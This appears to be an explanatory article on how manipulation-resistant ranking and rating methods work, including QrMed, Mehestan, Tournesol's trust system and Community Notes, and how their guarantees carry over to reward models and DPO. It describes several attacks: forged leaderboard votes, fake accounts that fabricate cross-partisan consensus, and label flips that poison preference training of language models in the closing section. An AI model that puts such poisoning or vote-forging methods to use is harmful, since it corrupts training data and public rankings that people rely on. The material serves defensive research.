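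Confidence intervals address the part of the problem caused by noise. LMArena has published rankings based on bootstrap intervals, computed by refitting the scores to many random resamples of the votes. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so models with overlapping intervals may share a rank. Under this rule, Huang and colleagues had to remove 29 votes instead of two to change which models shared first place on Chatbot Arena. On WebDev Arena, the number rose from 18 to 160.

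Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model's interval must end up entirely above that of the model it overtakes. On average, passing this test took 13 times as many edits as a simple swap. For 22nd place on Chatbot Arena, it took 19 removals instead of two, or 12 reversals instead of one.

Grouping models by their intervals also creates new boundaries, because a model can enter or leave a shared place when its interval barely overlaps with another. On Search Arena, changing the published ranking took 25 removals with intervals, compared with 61 without them.

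Intervals help less against forged votes. They describe how much the scores would vary if the site drew another sample of votes in the same way, but an attacker's votes aren't drawn that way. Resampling a dataset that contains forged votes gives intervals centred on the distorted scores. Extra votes also tend to narrow the intervals, even if they are forged. In the Chatbot Arena data, 25 well-chosen additions reduced a measure of total uncertainty by about 1%, so a successful forger can make a leaderboard look slightly more precise.

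## What changes when many people give ratings?

Many sites ask people to rate one item at a time instead of comparing two. Tournesol collects comparisons, but it has a similar problem because it fits each contributor's scores separately. Each video gets a personal score from every contributor who compared it, and the site has to combine these into a single public score.

### The shrunken mean

Suppose that n people rate an item, and that each rating x is the item's true score θ plus independent normal noise with variance v. With a Gaussian prior of variance σ², the loss is

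θ²/(2σ²) + Σ (θ − x)²/(2v).

Setting the derivative to zero gives θ/σ² = Σ(x − θ)/v, and solving for θ gives

θ = Σx/(n + m), with m = v/σ².

Statisticians call this a shrunken mean. It equals the ordinary average with m extra ratings of zero included. With m = 5, five ratings of 4 give a score of 2, and 95 ratings of 4 give 3.8.

Changing one rating on a scale of width M changes the sum by at most M, so it moves the score by at most M/(n + m). For a scale from −5 to 5 and m = 5, this limit is 1 with five raters and 0.1 with 95. Adding a rating x moves the score by (x − θ)/(n + m + 1), where θ is the old score. If the scale includes zero, θ also lies within it, so adding a rating moves the score by less than M/(n + m).

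Under normal noise, every rating adds a curvature of 1/v regardless of the score, so this limit falls as honest ratings arrive, whatever their values. With comparisons, the limit is not guaranteed to fall, because lopsided ones add almost no curvature.

As with comparisons, changing one rating can move the score without limit if people can enter any number. With 100 ratings and m = 5, changing a 0 to 1,050 moves the score by 10. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) combines ratings and comparisons in one MAP estimate and proves a limit on how far one edit to either can move the scores. When each item has its own score, that limit is 4σ² times the largest allowed comparison or rating, whichever is greater. The movement is unbounded if either comparisons or ratings have no maximum.

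Personal scores on Tournesol have no natural end points, unlike star ratings, which have a maximum. Hoang and colleagues report many scores more than 30 standard deviations from the mean, even after the software has put contributors' scores on a common scale.

### Why the mean and the median both fail

One person can submit many ratings, so limiting the effect of each rating does not limit a person's total effect. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) therefore sets the limit per voter. It defines a voting method as L-Lipschitz resilient if adding or removing any k voters moves each item's score by at most kL, whatever the voters report and however few of them there are. Changing a vote is equivalent to removing one voter and adding another, so it can move a score by at most 2L. The site should be able to make L as small as it likes.

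The mean doesn't protect against manipulation, because one person can move it to any value when ratings are unbounded. If 99 people give an item zero and one person gives it 1,000, the mean is 10. Even on a bounded scale, a person who is the only one to rate an item sets its mean.

When only one person votes, the median is as easy to control as the mean, and adding voters doesn't always make it harder. The median has a better reputation because an extreme vote counts for no more than a moderate one, but a single vote can still move it a long way. Suppose a million people give an item 0 and another million give it 10. Every value from 0 to 10 is then a median, and Allouah and colleagues take the one closest to zero, which is 0. One more vote of 10 moves the median to 10. The gap between the two groups can be any size, so no L works for every dataset.

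Medians do protect against a corrupted minority, which is a different guarantee. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, study panels of language models that grade other models' answers on several attributes. Some judges fail badly. In one benchmark, the software couldn't read the smallest judge's output on 33% of the samples, so it recorded zeros. Acharya and colleagues prove that one corrupted judge can bias the panel's average without limit, however large the panel. They replace the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. For a single attribute, this is the ordinary median. In tests with three judges and wildly wrong corrupted scores, the average's error grew by one to three orders of magnitude, while the geometric median's error stayed bounded.

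But two bad judges out of three also defeat the geometric median. Larger panels would tolerate more failures but add little accuracy, because the judges' errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, a panel of any size is at most as accurate as two independent judges. Many videos on an open platform are as vulnerable as a tiny panel, because an attacker can look for those with hardly any honest voters and easily outnumber them.

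### The quadratically regularised median

Allouah and colleagues add a prior to the median. Their quadratically regularised median, or QrMed, is the value of z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ |z − x_n|,

where x_n is the vote of voter n. It is a MAP estimate. The first term comes from a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance L. The second comes from assuming that votes follow a Laplace distribution around z, with density ½·exp(−|x − z|), under which extreme votes are less surprising than under a normal one. (If the Laplace noise has scale b instead of 1, L is the prior variance divided by b.)

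At the minimum, when no vote lies exactly at z,

z = L · (number of votes above z − number of votes below z).

Each vote pulls the score z towards itself with a force of one unit, however far away it is, while the prior pulls the score back to zero with a force of z/L. Votes exactly at z can each supply any force between −1 and 1, so the score can settle on them. With the mean, a vote's pull grows with its distance from the score, so more extreme votes have a larger effect.

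One voter can't move QrMed by more than L. Let q be its value before a new vote arrives. At a distance d to the right of q, the slope of the old loss is at least d/L, because the quadratic term's slope rises by d/L and the slopes of the other terms never fall. The new vote can lower the slope by at most 1, so the slope is still positive when d > L, and the new minimum can't lie there. The same holds on the left, and removing a voter reverses an addition, so the same bound applies. This is the strong-convexity argument again, with a tilt of 1 and a curvature of 1/L.

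With L = 1, the three estimates compare as follows:

| Votes | Mean | Median | QrMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker at 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Three honest votes of 3 and one hostile vote of −100 | −22.75 | 3 | 2 |
| Five honest votes of 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

In the first row, the attacker can raise the score to at most 1, even with a vote of a million. In the second, three voters pull up and one pulls down, which leaves a net force of 2. The score would be 3 without the hostile vote, so the attacker has moved it by the full limit. The median does better here because the honest voters agree and form a majority.

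The last row has no attacker, yet the score is only half of what everyone reported. In general, n voters who agree can move QrMed at most nL from zero, so the score would reach 10 only if five more people agreed with these voters.

Every resilient method has this limit. If an item without voters scores zero, an item with n voters must score within nL of zero, because removing all n voters returns its score to zero and, by the definition, can't move it by more than nL. QrMed lets scores move as far as the guarantee allows. The method can't distinguish five sincere enthusiasts from five attackers, so it has to treat them alike.

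Tournesol uses L = 0.1 and converts a score s to 100s/√(1 + s²) for display, on a scale from −100 to 100. One voter with a full vote can therefore bring an otherwise unrated video to about 10, and ten such voters can bring it to about 71. Aggregation also limits the effect of the large movements that Tournesol's weak prior allows in personal scores. Reversing one comparison can move a contributor's own score for a video by up to 100, but changing a personal score by any amount moves the public score by at most 0.2 at this step.

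Hoang and colleagues generalise QrMed in two ways. First, a vote with a large uncertainty pulls weakly until the public score is far from it. Second, they replace the median with the 20% quantile, which favours videos that most people consider good over videos that half the voters love and half hate. For this quantile, votes below the current score must pull four times as hard as votes above it. (The published formula mistakenly swaps these weights, which would give the 80% quantile.) No vote pulls with more than one unit of force, so the limit of L per voter still holds.

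### A mean that becomes exact with enough voters

Sometimes a site needs an actual average. The Lipschitz-robustified mean, or LrMean, provides one once enough people have voted. Allouah and colleagues compute it in three steps:

1. Find QrMed with L/4 in place of L, and call it q.
2. Clip every vote to the interval from q − nL/4 to q + nL/4.
3. Take the ordinary mean of the clipped votes.

The interval is narrow when there are few votes and widens as more arrive. A new voter can shift its centre and half-width by at most L/4 each, and their own clipped vote can move the mean by at most L/2. These bounds add up to L, so LrMean is L-resilient.

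If all votes lie between −Δ and Δ, so does q. When n is at least 8Δ/L, the interval contains every vote, so clipping changes nothing and LrMean equals the plain mean. For votes between −10 and 10 and L = 1, 80 voters are enough. The site does not need to know Δ in advance. If 80 people vote 0 and an attacker votes a million, clipping reduces the attacker's vote to 20.25 and LrMean is 0.25, whereas the plain mean is over 12,000.

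With few voters, LrMean is even more cautious than QrMed. For the three sets of votes in the table above, it gives 0.5, 1 and 2.5.

### Why people's scales need a common footing

So far, a vote of 3 has meant the same thing from everyone. In practice, one reviewer may choose "weak accept" and another "strong accept" to express the same opinion. Allouah and colleagues therefore treat two sets of ratings as equivalent if multiplying one set by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other.

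The obvious remedy of normalising each person's ratings separately can fail even if everyone is honest and agrees. Min-max normalisation, for example, sets each person's lowest rating to 0 and their highest to 1. Suppose there are 1,000 items, worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000, and each voter rates the two worst items and one other. That other item is always the highest-rated of the three, so it always gets a 1. Item 3 and item 1,000 therefore end up with the same score, and the correlation between the final scores and the true values is only about 0.08.

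Allouah and colleagues prove that this failure affects any reasonable method that normalises each voter's ratings separately and then aggregates item by item. The site therefore has to set each person's scale partly from other people's ratings, which opens a new route for attack. If an honest voter strongly prefers a to b, a malicious voter can rate the two almost equally to try to make the site shrink the honest voter's scale until that preference hardly counts. Using a few anchor items or a group of comparable voters as the standard isn't safe either, because an attacker with a tiny voting right might change which ones the site chooses.

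### How Mehestan works

Mehestan, named after an ancient Persian assembly, is Allouah and colleagues' method for setting these scales resiliently. It has four steps:

1. Apply min-max normalisation to each voter's ratings.
2. For each pair of voters who both gave different ratings to the same two items, compute how wide one voter's gaps are relative to the other's. Each voter's scaling factor is the LrMean of these ratios, with a default of 1.
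3. Compare the rescaled ratings of items that two voters share, and use LrMean again to find how far to shift each voter's ratings up or down.
4. For each item, take the QrMed of the rescaled and shifted ratings.

Suppose two equally large groups of voters agree about everything. Group A has rated items worth 1, 2 and 3, and group B has rated items worth 1, 2 and 5. There are enough voters for LrMean to equal the mean.

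| True value of the item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A after step 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | – |
| Group B after step 1 | 0 | 0.25 | – | 1 |
| Group A after step 2 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.75 | – |
| Group B after step 2 | 0 | 0.375 | – | 1.5 |

The groups share the first two items, and A's gap between them is twice B's. For a voter in group B, the ratios are 1 from their own group and 2 from group A, which average 1.5. For a voter in group A, they are 1 and 0.5, which average 0.75. Rescaling puts all the ratings on one scale, and the item worth 5 is again twice as far above the worst item as the one worth 3. Both groups now give the shared items the same ratings, so no shift is needed in step 3.

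Mehestan uses L/7 in each LrMean and QrMed so that the effects of one voter add up to at most L. The voter can change a rating by L/7 through the scaling factors. Each shift also includes errors in two voters' scaling factors, which LrMean can double, so these errors can contribute 4L/7. The voter's own part in the shift adds L/7, and their vote in step 4 adds the last L/7.

This limit applies to each item separately. A single voter can move many scores at once, each by up to L, including scores of items they never rated. The theorem on comparisons limits how far the whole list of scores can move, measured by Euclidean distance. For privacy, Allouah and colleagues add Laplace noise of scale L/ε to every score and conclude that the whole vote is ε-differentially private. That amount of noise is right for publishing one score, but if one voter can move all A scores by L, publishing the full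 list guarantees only Aε-differential privacy.

### What Mehestan recovers

Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan is also sparsely unanimous, meaning it recovers a preference that all voters share, up to a common scale and shift, even if each has rated only a few items. The result requires that any two voters have rated at least one pair of items in common, with each voter giving the two items different scores, and that enough voters rate each item.

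The published threshold is 8s²/L voters per item, where s is the largest difference between two items' true scores divided by the smallest non-zero difference. The four items above have s = 4, which gives 128 voters for L = 1. For 100 equally spaced items and L = 0.1, the threshold is about 784,000. These thresholds should be seven times larger, because the proof does not account for the use of L/7 in steps 2 and 3. The theorem shows that resilience and sparse unanimity are compatible, but few real sites would meet its conditions.

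In simulations, Mehestan works with far fewer voters. Allouah and colleagues generated 150 voters who all agreed about 300 items but used different scales. They set L to 0.2, repeated each experiment with five random seeds and measured the correlation between the results and the true scores. Mehestan essentially recovered the shared preference once each voter had rated about 20% of the items, which gave each item about 30 ratings. The median without normalisation did poorly even when voters rated half the items.

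Another test started with each voter rating 10% of the items, then hid some of those ratings, including the highest and lowest ratings of ten voters. With 40% of the data hidden, Mehestan's output still had a 100% correlation with its original output. Other experiments limited each voter to the top 60% or the bottom 60% of the items. Mehestan performed much better here than the median, with or without min-max normalisation, because someone who sees only good items uses the bottom of their scale for items that others would rate highly.

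The correlations show only part of what is lost by making scores resilient, since they don't change if all scores shrink by the same factor. The simulated voters also shared one opinion, which real voters rarely do. Hoang and colleagues tested the full Tournesol pipeline on simulated users whose tastes differed, along with untrustworthy users who scored everything the opposite way. When most users were trustworthy, a larger L gave more accurate scores. A small L helped when many users were untrustworthy, though the pipeline's trust system also contributed to that result. If L was too small, Mehestan barely rescaled anyone's scores, and the results became less accurate when users chose to rate mostly items they liked.

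Tournesol's live site runs a modified version because most contributors are not active enough for the original, which was also too slow for frequent updates on a server with four processor cores. The site selects the 100 sufficiently trusted contributors who have compared the most videos and fits everyone else's scale to theirs. It skips min-max normalisation because scores fitted to comparisons already have roughly similar scales.

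### Recovering a majority's view

Sparse unanimity applies only when every voter agrees, but combined with resilience it also covers cases with a few dissenters. Removing k dissenters moves each score by at most kL. A method with both properties must therefore approximately recover a nearly unanimous preference, as Allouah and colleagues point out. A site's operators would prefer a method that recovers the view of any majority, even when a large minority disagrees or lies, but the theorem on Mehestan doesn't guarantee that.

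If everyone already used the same scale, QrMed would return the majority's score once enough people had voted. With n voters at x and k voters elsewhere, the score is exactly x whenever n − k is at least |x|/L. If the share of voters at x stays fixed above one half, n − k grows with the number of voters and eventually reaches that threshold.

The difficulty comes from finding the scales. Averaging works in step 2 because a unanimous group's ratios follow a strict pattern, which gives every member the same final scale. A dissenter's ratios may not fit that pattern, and they can stretch one honest voter's ratings while compressing another's, so that the two voters' ratings of the same item no longer match. If dissenters remain a fixed share of the voters, the distortion need not fade as the site grows, because Lipschitz resilience limits the effect of each voter but not the combined effect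 of a fixed share of them.

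## What if the attacker controls many records or accounts?

Every limit so far grows in proportion to the number of edits or voters. An attacker who makes k edits can move the GBT scores by up to 2√2 · r_max · σ² · k, and k voters can move a Lipschitz-resilient public score by up to kL. Some attacks do move scores in proportion to k. Under a very strong prior, each added win raises an item's score by about r_max · σ², and k voters who report very high scores for an unrated item raise its QrMed to kL. The limits therefore protect a site only if something else keeps k small.

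Suppose 95 honest people each rate an item 0 on a scale from −5 to 5, and the site shrinks the mean towards zero by adding five extra ratings of 0. An attacker wants to raise the score. The site can accept ratings of any size, cap each rating at 5, or cap ratings and also average each person's ratings of the item into one before computing the score.

| Attack | No cap | Cap per record | Cap per person |
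|---|---|---|---|
| One account, one rating | No limit | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One account, 100 ratings | No limit | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| 100 accounts, one rating each | No limit | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A cap on each record limits the effect of a single extreme entry, but an attacker can still repeat a moderate one many times. Adding a cap per person prevents this unless the attacker opens more accounts. The last row improves only if the site limits how many accounts one person can run, or how much weight unknown accounts receive.

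### Pooled and layered estimates

A pooled estimate fits all records together, regardless of who made them, so someone who submits 1,000 of 10,000 comparisons counts as 1,000 edits towards the resilience limit. Model leaderboards pool records this way. So does Community Notes, the system on X in which volunteers write short notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes, although each account can rate a given note only once. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo et al., 2026) found that a small minority of users supplies a disproportionate share of the ratings.

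A layered estimate first fits a private score model to each person's records, then combines the scores across people. Tournesol works like this, and Fageot and colleagues developed the GBT models for its first layer. Their theorem bounds how far a misclick, or a stranger who alters one stored record, can move a contributor's private scores.

Regularisation hardly restrains a dishonest account owner, who chooses every record in the account. Under Tournesol's weak prior, the owner can give a video a private score of about 30 with 19 comparisons. Only the second step, which combines private scores into public ones, limits the owner's influence. If that step is L-Lipschitz resilient, the owner's vote adds at most L to each public score, however large their private scores are.

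Layering has drawbacks for honest contributors too. Someone who has carefully compared a video with fifty others gets no more than one full vote on it, and the site has to fit private scores to small, noisy datasets.

### How Tournesol limits fake accounts

Solidago, the software that Hoang and colleagues built for Tournesol, has six steps. It assigns trust, sets voting rights, fits private GBT scores, puts them on a common scale, combines them, and converts the results for display.

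Tournesol gives a trust of 1 to accounts with email addresses at domains where one person can't easily open many addresses. The World Health Organization's domain would qualify, unlike a free mail provider's. Other users gain trust when someone vouches for them. A user with trust T who vouches for n people passes 0.8 · T/(n + 5) to each. The 5 represents imaginary vouches that go to nobody, so a second or third vouch takes little away from the first. The software caps everyone's trust at 1.

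Hoang and colleagues prove that one user's vouches change the total trust of all accounts by at most four times that user's own trust. The people the user vouches for share at most 0.8 of that trust, the people they vouch for share at most 0.64, and the series 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … adds up to 4. A fully trusted traitor with a thousand fake accounts that all vouch for one another gives them a combined trust of about 3.9. The limit applies to each traitor separately, so an attacker with K trusted addresses can control up to 5K units of trust, and the whole defence depends on the email check.

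Most honest newcomers have no trust, and Tournesol's users wanted their comparisons to count. The second step therefore gives every account a minimum voting right on each video it has compared, but limits the total extra weight this creates to

2 + 0.1 × (total trust of the accounts that compared the video).

A video that no trusted account has compared gets at most 2 votes from untrusted accounts, whether there are ten of them or ten thousand. With 100 units of trust present, they get at most 12. (Private comparisons count half, because outsiders can't audit them.)

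With the later setting of L = 0.1, the 2 votes this cap allows untrusted accounts can bring a video to at most 0.2, which Tournesol displays as 19.6. Tournesol doesn't recommend videos below 20, so untrusted accounts alone can't get a video recommended. But one trusted account and two untrusted ones have up to 3 votes between them, enough for a displayed score of up to 28.7.

The cap also lets fake accounts take weight from honest newcomers. Suppose ten newcomers have judged a video to be very bad. They share 2 votes, and the video's QrMed score is −0.2. If 990 fake accounts then praise the video, each of the 1,000 accounts gets 0.002 of a vote. The score rises by almost 0.4, to about 0.196, although the fake accounts never hold more than 2 votes in total.

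### From private scores to the public one

The third step fits the private GBT scores without using trust. Owners can partly control how much their scores affect the public score, since adding consistent comparisons makes a private score look more certain.

The fourth step uses the scales of 100 highly active contributors as its standard, and a contributor needs a trust of only 0.1 to be one of them. A fully trusted user can vouch for 13 fake accounts that also vouch for one another, which gives each a trust of about 0.102. If all 14 accounts compare enough videos, the attacker holds 14 of the 100 places. Each place carries limited influence, but a tiny change in trust can decide who gets one, whereas the theorems assume that influence changes gradually with voting rights.

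This step also shifts and rescales all the scores by the same amounts, estimated from everyone's data. For the rescaling, each score has a weight inversely proportional to the number of videos its account has compared. This stops a prolific account from dominating, but as described the weight doesn't depend on trust, so a large group of fake accounts could still affect the rescaling.

In the fifth step, the public score moves by at most L times the total change in voting rights, provided that the scaled private scores stay fixed. An attacker who has disturbed the common scale has changed those inputs too. QrMed passes such changes on at no more than their full size, so the public score moves by at most

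L × (total change in voting rights) + (largest change in the other voters' scaled scores).

The cap on untrusted votes helps limit the first term. Nobody has proved a limit on the second term for the version Tournesol runs, and Hoang and colleagues say they have no end-to-end guarantee.

These vote counts are for QrMed. Tournesol instead uses the 20% quantile, which favours consensus and so makes videos harder to promote and easier to suppress. Getting an unrated video above 20 would then take nine full votes instead of three, and a single hostile vote could cancel four favourable ones.

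A change of 0.1 in the public score moves the displayed score by at most 10 points. But Tournesol's threshold for recommending a video is 20, so a video just below it needs only a fraction of a point more to be recommended.

Hoang and colleagues tested the pipeline's resilience in simulations with 30 users and 50 items, using 100 random seeds per setting. They varied the share of trustworthy users from 1% to 100% and L from 0.1 to 3, and let the untrustworthy users vouch for one another. With a small L, the public scores still correlated positively with the truth when most users were apparently untrustworthy. (The text says "trustworthy" here, which must be a slip.) This is encouraging, but the simulated attackers didn't create large numbers of accounts, target the thresholds or concentrate on one video. The live site shows only that the pipeline runs at scale. Its 190,000 comparisons cover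 35,000 videos, so the average video appears in about eleven comparisons, and many videos probably have very few voters.

### Coordinated raters on Community Notes

Community Notes faces far more determined attackers than Tournesol. Its core algorithm models the rating that user u gives note n, which is 0, 0.5 or 1, as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is the user's general leniency, and f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which mostly reflects politics. The note's score is i_n, and X displays a note only if i_n exceeds 0.40. If only users on one side of that scale like a note, the viewpoint term accounts for most of the high ratings and i_n stays low.

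Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) explain in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the algorithm regularises each of these quantities with a Gaussian prior, as in a GBT fit. With the other quantities fixed, i_n is a shrunken mean of the ratings after subtracting leniency and viewpoint. But the algorithm also estimates the viewpoints, so the loss contains a product of two unknowns. This makes it non-convex, and the resilience theorem doesn't apply.

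Goyal and colleagues call the prior "both a strength and a vulnerability". Attackers can exploit the prior because it treats a new user as politically neutral until enough ratings suggest otherwise, and the algorithm gives particular weight to agreement from outside a note's own camp.

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, who include members of X's Community Notes team, worked out how to forge agreement between camps. In simulations on real data, each of 100 fake accounts first rated 100 existing notes so as to acquire a chosen viewpoint. They ended up spread from −0.4 to 0.4, across much of the real range. The attacker can then have accounts from both sides praise a target note. For notes less than two weeks old, Selvam and colleagues estimated how often fewer than ten added ratings would be enough to pass the threshold:

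| Note's score before the attack | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (not displayed) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

They also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score, which can't happen in a GBT fit. If the users' parameters are fixed, scoring a note amounts to fitting a line to its ratings, plotted against the raters' viewpoints, and the score is the line's height at viewpoint zero. Suppose everyone who liked the note has a viewpoint near −0.5. A "not helpful" rating from someone at −1 pulls down that end of the line, which tilts it and raises its height at zero.

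The attack is cheap. Selvam and colleagues put the cost of ten accounts and ten ratings at $30.50, almost all of it for the accounts, because X requires a phone number for each one, at about $3 a month. They therefore looked for ways to make an attacker need more accounts. If only a random 1% of users could vote on each note, the attacker would need a hundred times as many, at a cost of about $3,000. X has deployed a less strict version, which recomputes each note's score from only the ratings that X requested and holds back the note if the new score differs too much from the original.

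These estimates cover only the core algorithm. X also looks for accounts that rate the same notes, rechecks scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four favourable ratings from each side. The forged accounts are designed to meet the last condition, but reusing them on many notes makes them easier to detect.

Honest users may also reverse a forged result, because a displayed note attracts more ratings. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 13,202 of 43,782 displayed notes, or 30.2%, later lost that status. Most of these reversals may be unrelated to manipulation, and readers will already have seen a note by the time it is reversed.

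### Can a site identify bad raters by their record?

A site can also give less weight to people whose ratings prove unreliable. Goyal and colleagues give each rater a weight that rises when the rater's judgements, after allowing for viewpoint, agree with the estimated quality of notes. In a test on 45 million real ratings, they replaced some raters' votes with partisan, random or always favourable ones. The corrupted raters' average weight fell to between about 0.5 and 0.6, compared with just over 1 for honest raters.

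Coordinated raters with ordinary histories were harder to stop. Goyal and colleagues formed 100 groups of real accounts from one side and had each group give the lowest rating to good notes from the other. Under the standard algorithm, a targeted note typically moved 0.30 standard deviations with groups of 10 and 0.57 with groups of 80. The new weights reduced this movement by 4% to 22%, depending on group size. An attacker could also rate honestly for months to build up weight and then use it on a few important notes.

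Attackers who control many accounts can help form the consensus used to judge raters' reputations. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's open-source algorithm on simulated data with 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes. The algorithm drops raters who match the final verdict on less than two thirds of their ratings. This filter worked well until bad raters made up about 12% of the population. Above that share, they shifted the verdicts enough to pass the test themselves, and no helpful notes got through. When bad raters targeted only one side's notes, they had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress all of that side's helpful notes, and the other side's notes were hardly affected. When honest raters were polarised or chose notes by viewpoint, as few as 5% bad raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

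### Bias that most raters share

Scores can also be bad when every rater is honest. In most of the simulations that Truong and colleagues ran with only honest raters, over 40% of the helpful notes stayed unpublished. When raters differed greatly in leniency, that share passed 80%. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of the published ones were unhelpful. These results depend on the simulated population, but no resilience limit could rule them out, because the errors arise from unedited data.

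Per-person limits can't correct a skewed population either, because they only stop any one person from counting too much. Hoang and colleagues suspect large biases among Tournesol's contributors. They suggest predicting how people who don't take part would have voted, which would in effect give more weight to contributors from under-represented groups. Attackers would then have a reason to claim to belong to those groups.

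## Do the guarantees carry over to reward models and language models?

Tournesol can give every video its own score because its videos form a fixed list. A language model can write an unlimited number of answers, so developers need scores for answers that nobody has judged.

A reward model supplies them. It is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Developers fit its weights to human comparisons by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss

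log(1 + exp(−(s₊ − s₋))),

where s₊ and s₋ are the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer. They then train the language model to earn high rewards, minus β times its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of this penalty.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It defines the score of an answer y as

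β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where π(y) is the answer's probability under the model in training and π_ref(y) is its probability under the original, called the reference model. Minimising the same loss over these scores trains the language model directly, so DPO is a Bradley-Terry fit whose scores come from the model's own probabilities.

*On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) puts GBT models, linear models and DPO into one general form. This form has one term per comparison, which depends only on the margin, and an optional penalty on the weights. The models differ in how the scores depend on the weights, and this determines which guarantees carry over.

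### Scores built from features

The simplest way to score unseen items is to describe each item a by a list of numbers, its feature vector x_a, and to make its score a weighted sum, θ_a = w · x_a. The features are fixed, and the fit learns only the weights w. With a Gaussian prior of variance σ² on each weight, the loss is

‖w‖²/(2σ²) + Σ [Φ(w · (x_a − x_b)) − r_ab · w · (x_a − x_b)].

If each item has its own feature, equal to 1 for that item and 0 for all others, this is the ordinary GBT loss.

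The resilience proof still works. The margin is linear in w, so every data term is convex, and the prior supplies a curvature of at least 1/σ² in every direction. An edit to a comparison of a and b changes the gradient by at most 2 · r_max · ‖x_a − x_b‖. Dividing by the curvature gives

‖w − w'‖ ≤ 2 · r_max · σ² · ‖x_a − x_b‖.

The score of any item c is w · x_c, so it moves by at most this distance times the length of x_c. If no feature vector is longer than B, then ‖x_a − x_b‖ is at most 2B, and k edits move no score by more than

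4 · r_max · σ² · B² · k.

Doubling every feature has the same effect as quadrupling σ², so a prior variance means little until the developer has fixed the scale of the features.

Each score can still move only a limited amount, but the ordinary GBT model's limit on the total movement of all the scores no longer holds. When items share features, one edit can move the scores of any number of items that nobody compared.

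Suppose two channels have 1,000 videos each, and a video's score is the sum of a weight for its channel and a weight of its own. The data contain one binary comparison, in which a video from the first channel beats a video from the second. With σ² = 1, the winner scores 0.49, and the other 999 videos in its channel score 0.25. The second channel's scores are the negatives of these. Reversing the comparison changes all 2,000 scores and moves the score vector by a Euclidean distance of about 22, while the limit for the ordinary model is 2.83.

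This spreading also makes features useful. In their 2025 paper on monotonicity, Fageot and colleagues simulated 20 items and found that knowing each item's group greatly reduced the comparisons needed for a given accuracy.

### When preferring an item lowers its score

When scores are computed from features, raising r_ab no longer always raises θ_a. Fageot and colleagues give an example in which a has features (1, 0) and b has features (2, 0). The margin of a over b is w₁ − 2w₁ = −w₁, so a preference for a pushes down w₁, which is also a's score.

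With one binary win for a over b and σ² = 1, a scores −0.52 and b scores −1.04, so the winner ranks above the loser. An item with features (0, 1) that has never been compared stays at zero and now ranks above both. To lift a above that item, an attacker would have to record a loss for a. The limit on how far scores can move still holds, but the direction they move now depends on the features.

For two items, Fageot and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the items have identical features or if

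x_a · x_b ≤ min(‖x_a‖², ‖x_b‖²).

In the example, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1. Two vectors of equal length always satisfy the condition.

With more items, checking each pair is not enough. Suppose one video is tagged "science", another "history" and a third both, and a video's score is the sum of its tags' weights. Every pair satisfies the condition. But if σ² = 1 and each pair has one comparison with a curvature of 1, strengthening the preference for the science video over the video with both tags lowers the science video's score by an eighth of the change in the comparison.

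The guarantees hold for any number of items if the matrix of dot products between the items' feature vectors has the following property. After adding any positive multiple of the identity matrix, the inverse has no positive entries off the diagonal, and each of its rows has a positive sum. Features with this property are called diffusion embeddings. Features that record a video's channel have it, with or without a separate weight for each video, because each video belongs to only one channel. Overlapping tags may lack it. For a given dataset, giving each item a strong enough feature of its own restores the property, but less information then passes between items. When Fageot and colleagues drew features at random, the property became rare as the items came to outnumber the features, and items usually outnumber features in a language model.

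A weaker property holds much more widely. Bareilles and colleagues prove that, near a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, adding a clear preference for one answer over another with a very small weight never reduces the margin between their scores. This result covers neural networks and DPO, but it doesn't guarantee which way either score moves. When they trained six Llama models with DPO, the preferred answer's score sometimes fell after a training step, and the rejected answer's score sometimes rose.

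### A guarantee for log-linear DPO

Theorists often study DPO with fixed features. In log-linear DPO, the probability of an answer is proportional to exp(w · ψ), where ψ is a feature vector of length at most 1 that describes the prompt and the answer. For pair i, let v_i be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one. The DPO margin is then

z_i = β · (w − w_ref) · v_i,

where w_ref holds the weights of the reference model. The gradient of this pair's loss is −βv_i/(1 + e^(z_i)). After someone flips the label, it is βv_i/(1 + e^(−z_i)). The difference is exactly βv_i, whatever the weights are. Changing the value of a GBT comparison likewise shifts the gradient by a constant.

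To make training end at particular weights, an attacker must flip labels whose shifts cancel the gradient of the total clean loss at those weights. Each shift has length at most 2β, so *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* concludes that the attacker needs at least G/(2β) flips, where G is the length of that gradient. Finding the smallest set of flips that works is computationally hard in general.

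In October 2026, Yang and colleagues used the same fact for defence. The length of the shift, β‖v_i‖, is the pair's impact score. Flipping a label changes only the sign of v_i, so a defender can compute every impact score without knowing which labels are false.

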